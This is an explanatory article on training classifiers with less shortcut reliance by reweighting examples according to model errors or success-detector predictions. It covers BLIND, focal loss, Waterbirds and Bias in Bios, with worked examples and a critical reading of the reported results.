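# Using a Model's Own Training Errors to Find Biased or Hard Examples: Success Detectors and Error-Based Reweighting

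## Shortcut features, groups, and why a model's mistakes can reveal them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into "waterbird" or "landbird", or short biographies into "nurse" or "surgeon". It learns from training examples, each an input paired with its correct class, the task label. If some other feature of the inputs goes along with the label in most of the examples, the classifier may come to rely on that feature, and it then fails on inputs where the feature and the label don't go together. Error-based reweighting methods try to correct this by making training examples count for more or less depending on which ones a model gets right or wrong. Some of these methods use the mistakes directly, while others train a second classifier, a success detector, to predict when the main model will be right. Their main attraction is that none of them needs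 a record of which group each training example belongs to. Such records "may be expensive or impossible to obtain", as Orgad and Belinkov (2022) put it in *BLIND*.

### Ordinary training and the features it picks up

For each input, a classifier assigns a probability to every possible class. A loss function turns these probabilities into a penalty. The usual loss function is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct class. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.105 when p is 0.9, 0.693 when p is 0.5, and 2.303 when p is 0.1.

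Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization or ERM, adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the average loss small:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Here x is an input, y its label, ℓ the loss and n the number of training examples. Every example has the same weight, 1/n. Reweighting means multiplying an example's loss by some factor, or repeating the example. The formula doesn't depend on how the model reaches its answers, so the model can learn to use any feature that lowers the average loss.

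In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut feature as one that works on data like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from it. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were always in the other two. The network did well on new pictures of the same kind but dropped to random guessing when the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned location instead of shape. They also describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. An ordinary test set can't expose a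 shortcut like this, because it comes from the same source as the training data and the shortcut works there too.

Newer systems still have this problem. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), an AI agent learned to answer factual questions by searching the web and mathematical questions by running code. During training, the factual questions came with a formatting cue. When the researchers added that cue to a mathematical question, the agent searched the web.

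### Groups and worst-group accuracy: the Waterbirds dataset

Much of the research on shortcuts uses a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or pelican, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are shown against an ocean or lake and 5% against a forest, and the proportions are reversed for landbirds. A model can therefore use the background as a shortcut.

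Papers often divide such data in one of two ways. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) call an example bias-aligned if a rule using only the shortcut would classify it correctly, and bias-conflicting if that rule would misclassify it. For example, a gull over the sea is bias-aligned, while a gull in a bamboo forest is bias-conflicting. The finer division has one group for each combination of label and attribute. Waterbirds has four groups, one for each type of bird on each type of background. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

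Average accuracy is the share of all examples that the model gets right. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group comes out lowest:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ P(\text{prediction} = y \mid \text{group} = g)$$

The two can lie far apart. An ordinarily trained image classifier in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, chose their settings to favour the worst group and still found 72.6% for waterbirds on land and 73.3% for landbirds on water, against 96.3% for waterbirds on water and 99.3% for landbirds on land. The plain mean of those four figures is about 85%. The average that they report is again 97.3%, because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the two difficult groups are rare. (The test set itself has as many waterbirds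 on land as on water, and likewise for landbirds, so that there are enough of the rare combinations to measure.)

### A thousand biographies

In a smaller, made-up example, a model has to identify the occupation in 1,000 short biographies with the job title removed, 500 of nurses and 500 of surgeons. Of the nurses, 450 are women and 50 are men; of the surgeons, 450 are men and 50 are women. Suppose the model reads only the pronoun, and answers "nurse" for "she" and "surgeon" for "he".

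| Group | Biographies | Model's answer | Correct | Kind of example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses, women | 450 | nurse | 450 | bias-aligned |
| Nurses, men | 50 | surgeon | 0 | bias-conflicting |
| Surgeons, men | 450 | surgeon | 450 | bias-aligned |
| Surgeons, women | 50 | nurse | 0 | bias-conflicting |

The model is right on 900 of the 1,000. Its average accuracy is 90% and its worst-group accuracy is zero.

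Ordinary training would lead a model to this shortcut, at least for a while, because using the pronoun alone cuts the average loss by more than half. A model that puts 0.5 on each occupation has an average loss of 0.693. A model that puts 0.9 on the occupation that usually goes with the pronoun has a loss of 0.105 on each of the 900 biographies where that occupation is correct and 2.303 on each of the other 100, for an average of 0.325.

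For social groups, researchers often report the difference in true positive rate, or TPR gap. The true positive rate for a gender g and an occupation y is the share of people of that gender and occupation whom the model recognizes as having that occupation:

$$\mathrm{TPR}_{g,y} = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid G = g,\ Y = y)$$

Here Y is the true occupation, Ŷ is the predicted occupation and G is the gender. The gap is the rate for one gender minus the rate for the other. Orgad and Belinkov use its absolute value. In the example, the model correctly classifies all the female nurses and none of the male ones, so the gap for nurses is 100 percentage points. The gap for surgeons is the same size but favours men.

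Real gaps are smaller than the one in the example. The measure comes from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a study of 397,340 online biographies in 28 occupations. One simple classifier, which used only which words occur in the text, recognized 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set but only 11.6% of those the classifier recognized, so a recruiter who relied on it would see the existing imbalance grow. When the researchers removed first names and swapped pronouns and other gendered words, the classifier's prediction changed for 5.5% of the biographies, which shows that it relied on gender, but far less than the model in the example.

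De-Arteaga and colleagues tried deleting pronouns and first names from the text. The gaps shrank, but for some occupations they stayed large. A separate classifier could still guess the person's gender from the remaining text about two times in three, on data where random guessing would be right half the time. Words such as "husband" and "women" carry some of the same information, and there are too many of them to delete. This is one reason to reweight the examples instead of editing their text.

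### Reading the groups off the mistakes

The pronoun model's 100 errors are exactly the 50 male nurses and the 50 female surgeons. Anyone can find these people without gender labels by comparing the model's answers with the listed occupations. The central idea of error-based reweighting is that if a model has learned the shortcut, its mistakes identify the people for whom the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

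Once these 100 examples have been identified, we can give them more weight. If each one counts nine times, "she" goes with 450 nurses and, in effect, 450 surgeons, so the pronoun no longer carries any information about the occupation. A model trained on the reweighted data has to use something else in the text to predict the occupation.

But this method works only to the extent that the model relied on the shortcut. A second model might read the whole biography, ignore the pronoun, and classify 90% of each group correctly. Its average accuracy would match the pronoun model's, with 900 of the 1,000 correct. Its errors would be 45 female nurses, 5 male nurses, 45 male surgeons and 5 female surgeons. Only 10 of these 100 are bias-conflicting, the same share as in the full data, so the error set (the training examples that a model misclassifies) provides no information about gender.

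Actual error sets fall between the two. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues stopped a first model early and collected its training errors, which included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land made up 19.1% of the error set, compared with 1.2% of the training images, but most of the errors were still other images.

### What has to be true

We have assumed so far that the model learns the shortcut before it learns the task. Nam and colleagues tested when this happens, using images of handwritten digits in which 99% of the examples of each digit shared a characteristic colour. A network trained on these images to name the digit reached 50.3% accuracy on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network whose training images had no such link. When the task was instead to name the colour, with the digit as the possible shortcut, the skewed training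 data barely affected accuracy (99.97%, compared with 100%). They concluded that a correlation misleads a network only if the correlated feature is easier to learn than the intended one. When it is easier, the loss on bias-aligned examples quickly falls to almost zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting examples rises at first and falls only later.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) calls this preference for easy features simplicity bias, and warns that the unwanted feature is not always the easy one. If nearly every surgeon's biography contained the word "surgery", that word might be as easy to learn as the pronoun, and the early mistakes would have little to do with gender.

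Timing also matters because large networks can memorize their training data, leaving no errors to collect. When Sagawa and colleagues trained their Waterbirds classifier for 300 epochs, or passes through the data, it got every training image right, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but scored 60.0% on its worst group in the test. After a single epoch, it was right on 86.2% of the training images overall and 7.1% of those in its worst group. (The background may not fully explain that low figure, since waterbirds are also the rarer class, at 23% of the images.) *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the same pattern in its ordinarily trained models, which often fitted the minority examples in the training set perfectly but did poorly on new ones. The errors are therefore informative only if training stops early enough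 or something else keeps the model from memorizing.

The training data must also contain some bias-conflicting examples for the model to get wrong. If all 500 nurses were women and all 500 surgeons men, the pronoun model would make no mistakes, and nothing in the data would show that it shouldn't rely on the pronoun. Mucsányi and colleagues call this case unsolvable without further information. They argue that no algorithm can supply that information, because people decide what counts as a bias when they decide what the task is. If the task were to predict gender instead of occupation, occupation would be the shortcut in the same 1,000 biographies.

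Finally, the task labels have to be right. A female nurse mislabeled as a surgeon would be among the pronoun model's errors and look just like a female surgeon. The Waterbirds dataset has such label errors. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that three species labeled "waterbird" are landbirds. The labels place an image of one of these birds against a forest in the smallest and hardest group, and a model that correctly calls it a landbird is counted as wrong.

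### Older methods that favour difficult examples

Giving extra weight to examples a model finds difficult predates the work on shortcuts. Boosting aims to raise overall accuracy by building a strong classifier from a series of weak ones. In its best-known form, each new classifier gives more weight to the examples that the earlier ones got wrong. Hard-example mining selects training examples that the current model handles badly. It is common in object detection, where a detector may have to check around 100,000 places in a single image, nearly all of them empty background. Each easy background patch adds only a little loss, but their combined loss can outweigh the loss from the few places that contain an object.

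Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, dealt with this by changing the loss itself:

$$\mathrm{FL}(p) = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\,\log(p)$$

As before, p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The factor in front shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1, and γ controls how fast. With γ = 0, the formula is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, the setting that worked best in their experiments, the loss on an example at p = 0.9 is 100 times lower than under cross-entropy, while the loss on a misclassified example, at p = 0.5 or less, is at most four times lower.

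In the example of the thousand biographies, where the pronoun model puts 0.9 on its answer each time, the 100 bias-conflicting biographies account for about 71% of the total loss under cross-entropy and more than 99% under focal loss with γ = 2. The formula doesn't use any information about groups or shortcuts, so it would do the same for 100 biographies that were badly written or mislabeled. Lin and colleagues contrast focal loss with robust losses, an older tool that reduces the weight of the examples with the largest errors because they may be outliers. Orgad and Belinkov set their weights with a variant of focal loss in which the factor in front depends on a second model's confidence instead of the main model's.

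## How to train a success detector and turn its output into weights

BLIND, Orgad and Belinkov's method, trains a text classifier and a success detector side by side. For each training example, the detector estimates how likely the classifier is to be right. The example loses most of its weight in the classifier's training if the estimate is close to the actual result, and keeps most of it if the estimate is far off.

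### The main model and the detector

The main model has an encoder and a linear layer, and training adjusts both. The encoder is a large neural network that turns the text into a vector (a list of numbers). Orgad and Belinkov used BERT and DeBERTa as encoders, two language models already trained on large amounts of text. The linear layer gives each class a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector plus a constant, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

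The detector is another linear layer on the same vector, and it outputs one score for success and one for failure. BERT's vector has 768 numbers, so the detector has 1,538 parameters, compared with 110 million in BERT.

The detector learns to predict the success indicator s, which is 1 if the main model's top class matches the task label and 0 otherwise. The training program recomputes s each time an example comes up. If the model classifies a female surgeon as a nurse in the first epoch, s is 0 for that example, and if it classifies her correctly in the third, s becomes 1.

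The detector has its own cross-entropy loss, and the gradient of that loss updates only the parameters of the detector's layer. If it also updated the encoder, the encoder would learn to make success easier to predict, which is not part of the task.

### From a probability to a weight

Let q be the probability that the detector gives to the true value of s, and p the probability that the main model gives to the correct class. The main model's loss on the example is

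$$\ell = -(1-q)^{\gamma}\,\log p$$

This loss is ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by a weight, (1 − q)^γ. With γ = 2, the weight is 0.01 when q is 0.9, 0.25 when q is 0.5, and 0.81 when q is 0.1.

Equation (1) in the paper omits the minus sign, so taken literally, it would reward the main model for giving the correct class a probability near zero. The minus sign is clearly intended, because according to the paper, γ = 0 gives the usual negative log likelihood.

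The main model's update must also treat the weight as a constant. Otherwise, training could lower the loss without improving classification. If the encoder's vector changed so that q rose from 0.9 to 0.95, the weight would fall from 0.01 to 0.0025, and the loss would drop by three quarters.

Because q refers to the true value of s, the formula also reduces the weight of predictable failures. If the main model is wrong and the detector gave failure a probability of 0.9, the weight is 0.01, the same as for a predictable success. Some later versions of BLIND differ on this point. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *FairLangProc*, which presents a Python package of that name, base the weight on the predicted probability of success, whatever the main model's actual result. The two rules agree when the main model is right and give opposite weights when it is wrong:

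| Main model | Detector's probability of success | Weight in BLIND (γ = 2) | Weight based on predicted success (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| right | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| wrong | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| wrong | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

*EMO-Debias* (Lin, Chou and colleagues, 2025) also uses predicted success. Its models recognize emotions in speech, and a recording can carry several emotions at once, so a prediction can be partly right. The detector therefore predicts the share of emotion labels that the main model gets right, and its loss is added to the main model's loss to form a single objective.

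### Choosing how strongly to reweight

The exponent γ controls how unequal the weights are. Orgad and Belinkov tried five values:

| γ | Weight at q = 0.9 | Weight at q = 0.5 | Weight at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0625 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.00000001 | 0.0039 | 0.43 |
| 16 | practically 0 | 0.000015 | 0.19 |

At γ = 16, almost all the weight goes to examples on which the detector is confidently wrong. Some training runs with high γ collapsed to very low accuracy.

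To make training more stable, Orgad and Belinkov divided the detector's scores by a temperature t before the softmax. A higher temperature pulls the probabilities towards 0.5. For example, scores that give q = 0.9 at t = 1 give 0.75 at t = 2 and about 0.57 at t = 8. With γ = 2, the weight rises from 0.01 to 0.06 and then to 0.19. They tried t = 1, 2, 4 and 8 with each value of γ, for 20 combinations in total, and chose by task accuracy alone.

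Suppose that, in the example of the thousand biographies, the main model still relies only on the pronoun and its vector contains nothing else. The model is right for 90% of the women and 90% of the men, so the detector can do no better than give every example a 0.9 probability of success. With γ = 1, each of the 900 correct examples gets a weight of 0.1, and each of the 100 errors gets 0.9. Among the women, the 450 nurses then have the same total weight as the 50 surgeons, 45, which makes the pronoun useless as a shortcut.

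A larger γ can overcorrect. With γ = 2, the nurses' total weight falls to 4.5 and the surgeons' is 40.5, so "she" goes with "surgeon" in 90% of the weighted data. The pronoun is then a useful shortcut again, but in the opposite direction.

In this example, the detector has learned only the overall success rate, so it gives every biography the same prediction. BLIND's weights still separate errors from correct predictions, because they depend on the true s. Orgad and Belinkov trained a control model in which the detector learned random labels instead of s. But the control's weights don't depend on whether the main model is right, so it can't show how much of BLIND's effect comes from what the detector learns about individual examples. A detector that always outputs the current success rate would be a better control for measuring this.

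### What one linear layer can read

The detector's input never includes the task label, and in that sense Orgad and Belinkov are right to describe it as having no knowledge of the task. But the input comes from an encoder that is learning the task, and the main model's classifier is a linear layer on the same vector, so the detector can learn to compute the same class scores. If the model is usually right when it answers "nurse" and often wrong when it answers "paralegal", the detector can learn this, even if the difference has nothing to do with gender.

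A linear layer has more trouble with combinations of features. Suppose one feature in the vector, g, is +1 for "she" and −1 for "he", and another, o, is +1 for a text about nursing and −1 for a text about surgery. The pronoun model is right when the two signs agree. To predict this, the detector would need a score ag + bo + c that is positive when the signs agree and negative when they differ. No choice of a, b and c works, because the two scores that should be positive add up to 2c, and so do the two that should be negative, so 2c would have to be both positive and negative. The detector can recognize the mismatch only if the encoder has already combined the pronoun and the occupation into a single feature.

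The main model's confidence is similarly hard to capture with a linear score. With two classes, the model is confident at both ends of its output scale and unsure in the middle, but a linear score can only rise or fall along that scale.

A two-layer detector could handle both cases, and the example code in *FairLangProc* uses one. Orgad and Belinkov suggest that a stronger detector might remove more bias by catching more of the main model's failures. But they want the detector to respond to simple features, which they expect to be the biased ones, and a stronger detector would also pick up complicated ones.

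*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used the internal vectors of newer language models to predict, before the models began to answer, whether they would solve mathematics or programming problems. The results below are AUROC scores, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is guessing). For the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a linear layer reached 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a predictor based on the words in the question. A more complex detector isn't always better. For example, a small neural network did better than a linear layer for GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting (0.76 against 0.64), but much worse for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B (0.56 against 0.91).

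Success is partly predictable from superficial features such as question length. For the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-1.5B, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that question length alone predicted success on a single attempt better than the linear layer did, scoring 0.73 against 0.68. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone scored 0.657, while a linear layer still scored 0.881 after the researchers removed the part of each number in the vector that length could explain linearly.

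Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained linear layers on trivia questions. The layers also predicted success on other factual datasets, which suggests that they had learned more than the quirks of one dataset. None of these experiments used the predictions to reweight training, but they show that a detector can be accurate for reasons unrelated to any social group, such as text length.

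### Debiased focal loss and the demographics detector

BLIND uses the debiased focal loss from *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019). (The formula there lacks the minus sign too.) That paper covers tasks where the shortcut was already known. In natural language inference, for example, a model has to decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. In some datasets, words such as "nobody" and "not" in the hypothesis often appear with the answer "contradiction", so a model can do well without using the premise.

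Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier on the same task but gave it only the hypothesis. Each example's weight is (1 − b)^γ, where b is the probability this classifier gives to the correct task label. They used γ = 2 throughout and kept the second classifier's gradient out of any encoder it shared with the main model. They discarded the second classifier after training.

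They also tested the method on fact-checking, where the second classifier got the claim without the evidence. The loss raised BERT's accuracy from 56.5% to 64.0% on a test set balanced so that the claim alone didn't help predict the label, but lowered it from 86.0% to 83.1% on the ordinary development set. Their other method, which multiplies the two models' predictions during training, did better on both sets, with 66.3% and 86.5%.

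Orgad and Belinkov also built a version that replaces the success detector with a demographics detector, which predicts the person's gender or race from the encoder's vector. This version gives less weight to examples whose group is easy to predict.

| Method | Input to the second classifier | What it predicts | What the method requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased focal loss | features known to be biased | the task label | knowledge of the shortcut |
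| Demographics detector | the encoder's vector | the group label | a group label for every training example |
| BLIND | the encoder's vector | whether the main model is right | neither |

Weighting by the demographics detector favours texts that reveal less about gender, rather than directly selecting bias-conflicting examples. If a female nurse's biography and a female surgeon's reveal gender equally clearly, both get the same weight, and the link between gender and occupation stays as strong as before. The method still removed more bias than the success detector in most of Orgad and Belinkov's comparisons.

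### How this differs from adversarial removal

Adversarial removal also trains a second classifier, the adversary, to predict a protected attribute. But it then changes the main model so that the adversary fails. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, update the main model's parameters W using

$$\nabla_W L_P - \mathrm{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A}\nabla_W L_P - \alpha\,\nabla_W L_A$$

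Here L_P is the task loss and L_A is the adversary's loss. The first term is the usual gradient of the task loss. The second removes the part of that gradient that affects the adversary's loss, so that improving on the task can't help the adversary. The third reverses the adversary's gradient, so that the main model's updates increase the adversary's loss, and α controls the strength of this term.

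BLIND shrinks each example's gradient without changing its direction. The loss doesn't directly penalize the encoder for retaining information about gender. This also makes training simpler, because the two models aren't trained against each other. Orgad and Belinkov tried adversarial training early on and found it too unstable to be practical.

Adversarial removal can also appear to have worked when it hasn't. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) found that the method reduced the demographic information in a text model's vectors but could leave some behind. They warn against trusting the adversary's score during training and recommend checking with a separately trained classifier, preferably on new data.

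*MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025) combines the two approaches, with a success detector on every layer of the encoder. After one epoch of ordinary training, it flags the examples with a high predicted chance of success, along with those the main model gets wrong. Further classifiers then learn to distinguish flagged examples from the rest, and their reversed gradients train the encoder to make the two groups indistinguishable. The success detectors' own gradients still don't reach the encoder.

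### The procedure step by step

For each batch of training examples, BLIND works as follows:

1. Run the texts through the encoder and the main classifier, and calculate the cross-entropy loss for each example.
2. Set s to 1 for each example that the main model classifies correctly and to 0 for the others.
3. Give the encoder's vectors to the detector, blocking any gradient back to the encoder. Divide the detector's scores by t, apply the softmax, and take q, the probability of the true s.
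4. Multiply each example's loss by (1 − q)^γ, treating this weight as a constant, and update the encoder and the main classifier.
5. Update the detector with its own cross-entropy loss for predicting s. Orgad and Belinkov used a learning rate of 0.001 here and 0.00005 for the main model, so the detector can adjust quickly as s changes.

They repeated this for 10 epochs, kept the version from the epoch with the best validation accuracy, and ran every experiment with five random seeds. Only the main model is needed after training.

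## What success detectors pick up and how much bias they remove

Orgad and Belinkov tested BLIND on tweets, where the shortcut is dialect, and on biographies, where it is gender. On the biographies, BLIND improved two measures of bias much more than a control model did, but accuracy fell by three to four points. On the tweets, most of its gains are small enough to be due to chance. The experiments also don't show whether the detector's predictions about individual examples matter, because a detector that gave every example the same prediction would already shift weight towards the main model's errors.

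### Two tasks and several measures of bias

The first task is to tell happy tweets from sad ones, using 100,000 tweets labeled by their emojis. Each tweet also has a dialect label, African American English or Standard American English, which is based on the author's location and serves as a proxy for race. Orgad and Belinkov built a shortcut into the training data by making 70% of the happy tweets African American English and 70% of the sad ones Standard American English. A model that used only dialect would be right on 70% of the training tweets, compared with 90% for the pronoun model in the thousand-biographies example.

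The second task uses the biographies from *Bias in Bios*, without the sentence that states the occupation. Here the researchers left the training data as it was, so the shortcut is as strong as the real imbalance in each of the 28 occupations.

Both tasks use 65% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 25% for testing. Within each class, the validation and test sets have equal numbers from both groups, so linking group to label does not help a model on those sets.

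With several classes there are several TPR gaps, and the researchers combine them into a root mean square:

$$\mathrm{TPR}_{\mathrm{RMS}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y \in C}\left(\mathrm{TPR}_{a,y} - \mathrm{TPR}_{b,y}\right)^2}$$

Here C is the set of classes, and a and b are the two groups. Independence measures how much the model's predictions differ between groups, whatever the true labels are. Sufficiency measures how much the true labels differ between groups among examples that received the same prediction. Both are sums of distances between probability distributions, and zero is best. For occupations, another measure is the correlation between the TPR gaps and the share of women in each occupation in the training data. A correlation near 1 means the gap favours women most in the occupations where women are most common.

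### Tweets: a small gain over the control

The table gives averages over five random seeds, taken from the full results in the paper's published version. The control is the model whose detector was trained on random labels.

| Encoder | Training | Accuracy | TPR gap (RMS) | Independence | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | ordinary | 0.779 | 0.267 | 0.045 | 0.027 |
| BERT | control | 0.780 | 0.253 | 0.038 | 0.025 |
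| BERT | BLIND | 0.761 | 0.240 | 0.030 | 0.021 |
| BERT | demographics detector | 0.762 | 0.124 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| DeBERTa | ordinary | 0.775 | 0.270 | 0.047 | 0.032 |
| DeBERTa | control | 0.783 | 0.243 | 0.033 | 0.025 |
| DeBERTa | BLIND | 0.782 | 0.243 | 0.028 | 0.022 |
| DeBERTa | demographics detector | 0.766 | 0.177 | 0.009 | 0.008 |

With DeBERTa, BLIND and the control have the same TPR gap. With BERT, BLIND's gap is 0.013 lower, but the standard deviation across seeds is 0.020 for BLIND and 0.010 for the control. BLIND also does better on independence with BERT, and this difference is more convincing (0.030 for BLIND and 0.038 for the control, with standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.002).

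The control also helps in judging how much results vary by chance. If its random labels are half successes and half failures, its detector can do no better than give each example a probability of 0.5, so every example gets the same weight, 0.5^γ. This uniform weighting has little effect with AdamW, the optimizer used here, because AdamW rescales its updates to the recent size of the gradients. The control is therefore close to a repeat of ordinary training, yet its TPR gap is lower than ordinary training's by 0.014 with BERT and 0.027 with DeBERTa. BLIND lowers the gap by 0.027 with both models, which is no more than the control does with DeBERTa.

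An earlier version of the paper, titled *Debiasing NLP Models Without Demographic Information*, makes BLIND look much better. In its main table, the control's TPR gap with BERT is 0.480, against 0.221 for BLIND. The 0.480 is almost certainly a mistake. With two classes, a root mean square of 0.480 would require the two gaps to add up to at least 0.679. In ordinary training they add up to 0.472, and the control's accuracy, independence and sufficiency were all nearly the same as ordinary training's. Someone probably put the sum of the gaps in the wrong column.

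The versions also differ on DeBERTa. In the earlier one, choosing γ and t by accuracy gave a gap of 0.279, slightly worse than ordinary training, and BLIND reached 0.243 only when the researchers used race labels to help choose the settings. The published version also reports 0.243, but labels it simply as BLIND. It describes a different rule for choosing settings by accuracy, so whether BLIND helped DeBERTa at all seems to have depended on the rule.

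The totals in the table don't show which tweets the model got better or worse at, but we can estimate this. The test set has four groups of about equal size. If both gaps favour the dialect that went with the label in training, then accuracy on bias-aligned tweets exceeds accuracy on bias-conflicting tweets by half the sum of the gaps. With BERT, that sum was 0.472 for ordinary training and 0.403 for BLIND, which gives:

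| Training (BERT) | Bias-aligned tweets | Bias-conflicting tweets |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 89.7% | 66.1% |
| control | 89.1% | 66.9% |
| BLIND | 86.2% | 66.0% |

By this estimate, BLIND narrowed the gap by making BERT worse on the tweets that the shortcut helps, without improving it on the tweets that the shortcut harms. DeBERTa's accuracy on bias-conflicting tweets rose from about 65% to 68% with BLIND, but it also reached 68% in the control.

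The demographics detector removed much more bias. With BERT, it brought the independence metric to zero, so the model predicted "happy" equally often for both dialects. Accuracy must therefore have been about the same on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting tweets, roughly 76%, which is a gain of about ten points for the bias-conflicting tweets. The remaining TPR gap of 0.124 means the model classified both happy and sad tweets more accurately in one dialect than in the other.

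### Biographies: a clearer gain, at a price

| Encoder | Training | Accuracy | TPR gap (RMS) | Correlation with share of women | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | ordinary | 0.864 | 0.136 | 0.809 | 1.559 |
| BERT | control | 0.864 | 0.140 | 0.796 | 1.602 |
| BERT | BLIND | 0.826 | 0.137 | 0.694 | 1.097 |
| BERT | demographics detector | 0.834 | 0.122 | 0.602 | 0.709 |
| DeBERTa | ordinary | 0.864 | 0.134 | 0.819 | 1.597 |
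| DeBERTa | control | 0.865 | 0.129 | 0.795 | 1.403 |
| DeBERTa | BLIND | 0.835 | 0.123 | 0.638 | 0.906 |
| DeBERTa | demographics detector | 0.829 | 0.113 | 0.619 | 0.794 |

BLIND beat the control on correlation and sufficiency with both encoders. With BERT, its advantage in correlation was much larger than the variation between seeds (standard deviations of 0.07 for BLIND and 0.01 for the control). Sufficiency improved by about a third but varied more, with standard deviations of 0.47 and 0.34.

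The TPR gap itself hardly moved. With BERT it was 0.137, against 0.136 for ordinary training, and the reduction with DeBERTa wasn't statistically significant. BLIND's BERT model therefore treated men and women as differently as before, but the differences followed the occupations' gender balance less closely. For someone worried that a recruiting tool will widen existing imbalances, that is an improvement. A female surgeon who wants the same chance of being recognized as a male one may have gained nothing. (Independence can't separate the methods here. With BERT it rounds to 0.01 for ordinary training, the control and BLIND alike.)

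These gains came with a loss of 3.8 points of accuracy with BERT and 2.9 with DeBERTa, while the control lost none. This makes the comparison harder to interpret, because a model can become less biased just by becoming worse. For example, a model that called everyone a professor would have no TPR gap in any occupation. Orgad and Belinkov found that accuracy and the bias measures both tend to fall as γ rises. A fairer control would have lost as much accuracy as BLIND, for some reason unrelated to success or gender. Accuracy loss doesn't fully explain the reduction in bias, though. With BERT, the model trained with the demographics detector lost less accuracy than the one trained with BLIND, and its bias fell more on every measure.

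Orgad and Belinkov also compared BLIND with *Just Train Twice*, which reduced the gap on tweets further, to 0.194 with BERT, although its settings came from a search that used group labels. It did little on biographies.

### Later runs of BLIND

In *Leveraging Prototypical Representations for Mitigating Social Bias without Demographic Information*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2024) reran BLIND's code on both tasks with five seeds, training for one epoch instead of ten and using a newer version of DeBERTa. Belinkov also co-wrote the BLIND paper, so this isn't a fully independent replication. The table gives percentages, with standard deviations for the gaps.

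| Task | Encoder | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, BLIND | TPR gap, ordinary | TPR gap, BLIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | BERT | 79.2 | 76.5 | 25.3 ± 0.8 | 22.7 ± 2.4 |
| Tweets | DeBERTa-V3 | 78.4 | 77.2 | 29.6 ± 1.6 | 27.3 ± 2.8 |
| Biographies | BERT | 83.4 | 82.5 | 14.7 ± 0.5 | 13.8 ± 1.2 |
| Biographies | DeBERTa-V3 | 83.4 | 82.4 | 14.6 ± 0.8 | 13.9 ± 1.5 |

The TPR gap was smaller with BLIND in all four cases, by 0.7 to 2.7 points. No single reduction is much larger than the variation between BLIND's seeds, but a small real effect is likely because all four results agree. The gap's standard deviation was also higher with BLIND than with ordinary training in every case, so someone who trains only one model could end up with no improvement.

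Separation, another measure in the same experiments, changed more. It compares the model's predictions for the two groups among examples with the same true label. For tweets with BERT, it fell from 0.11 to 0.05, with standard deviations of 0.003 or less, but these runs had no control.

DAFair, the method Iskander and colleagues propose in that paper, had a smaller TPR gap than BLIND in all four cases. It starts from pairs of sentences, one introducing a man's biography and the other a woman's, and penalizes the model if a biography's vector is closer to one sentence than to the other. It needs no group labels, but someone has to know in advance that gender is the problem. Iskander and colleagues suggest that DAFair does better because BLIND weights examples by difficulty and doesn't address social bias directly.

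*Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses a more direct signal than success. The task is to predict whether an answer on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange is helpful, and the clues about the answer's author come from the "About me" text in their profile. The method finds the directions in which the answers' vectors vary most closely with the profiles' vectors, then removes those directions from the answers' vectors. This often worked at least as well as removal with explicit group labels. The method handles several attributes at once but requires a second text about each person.

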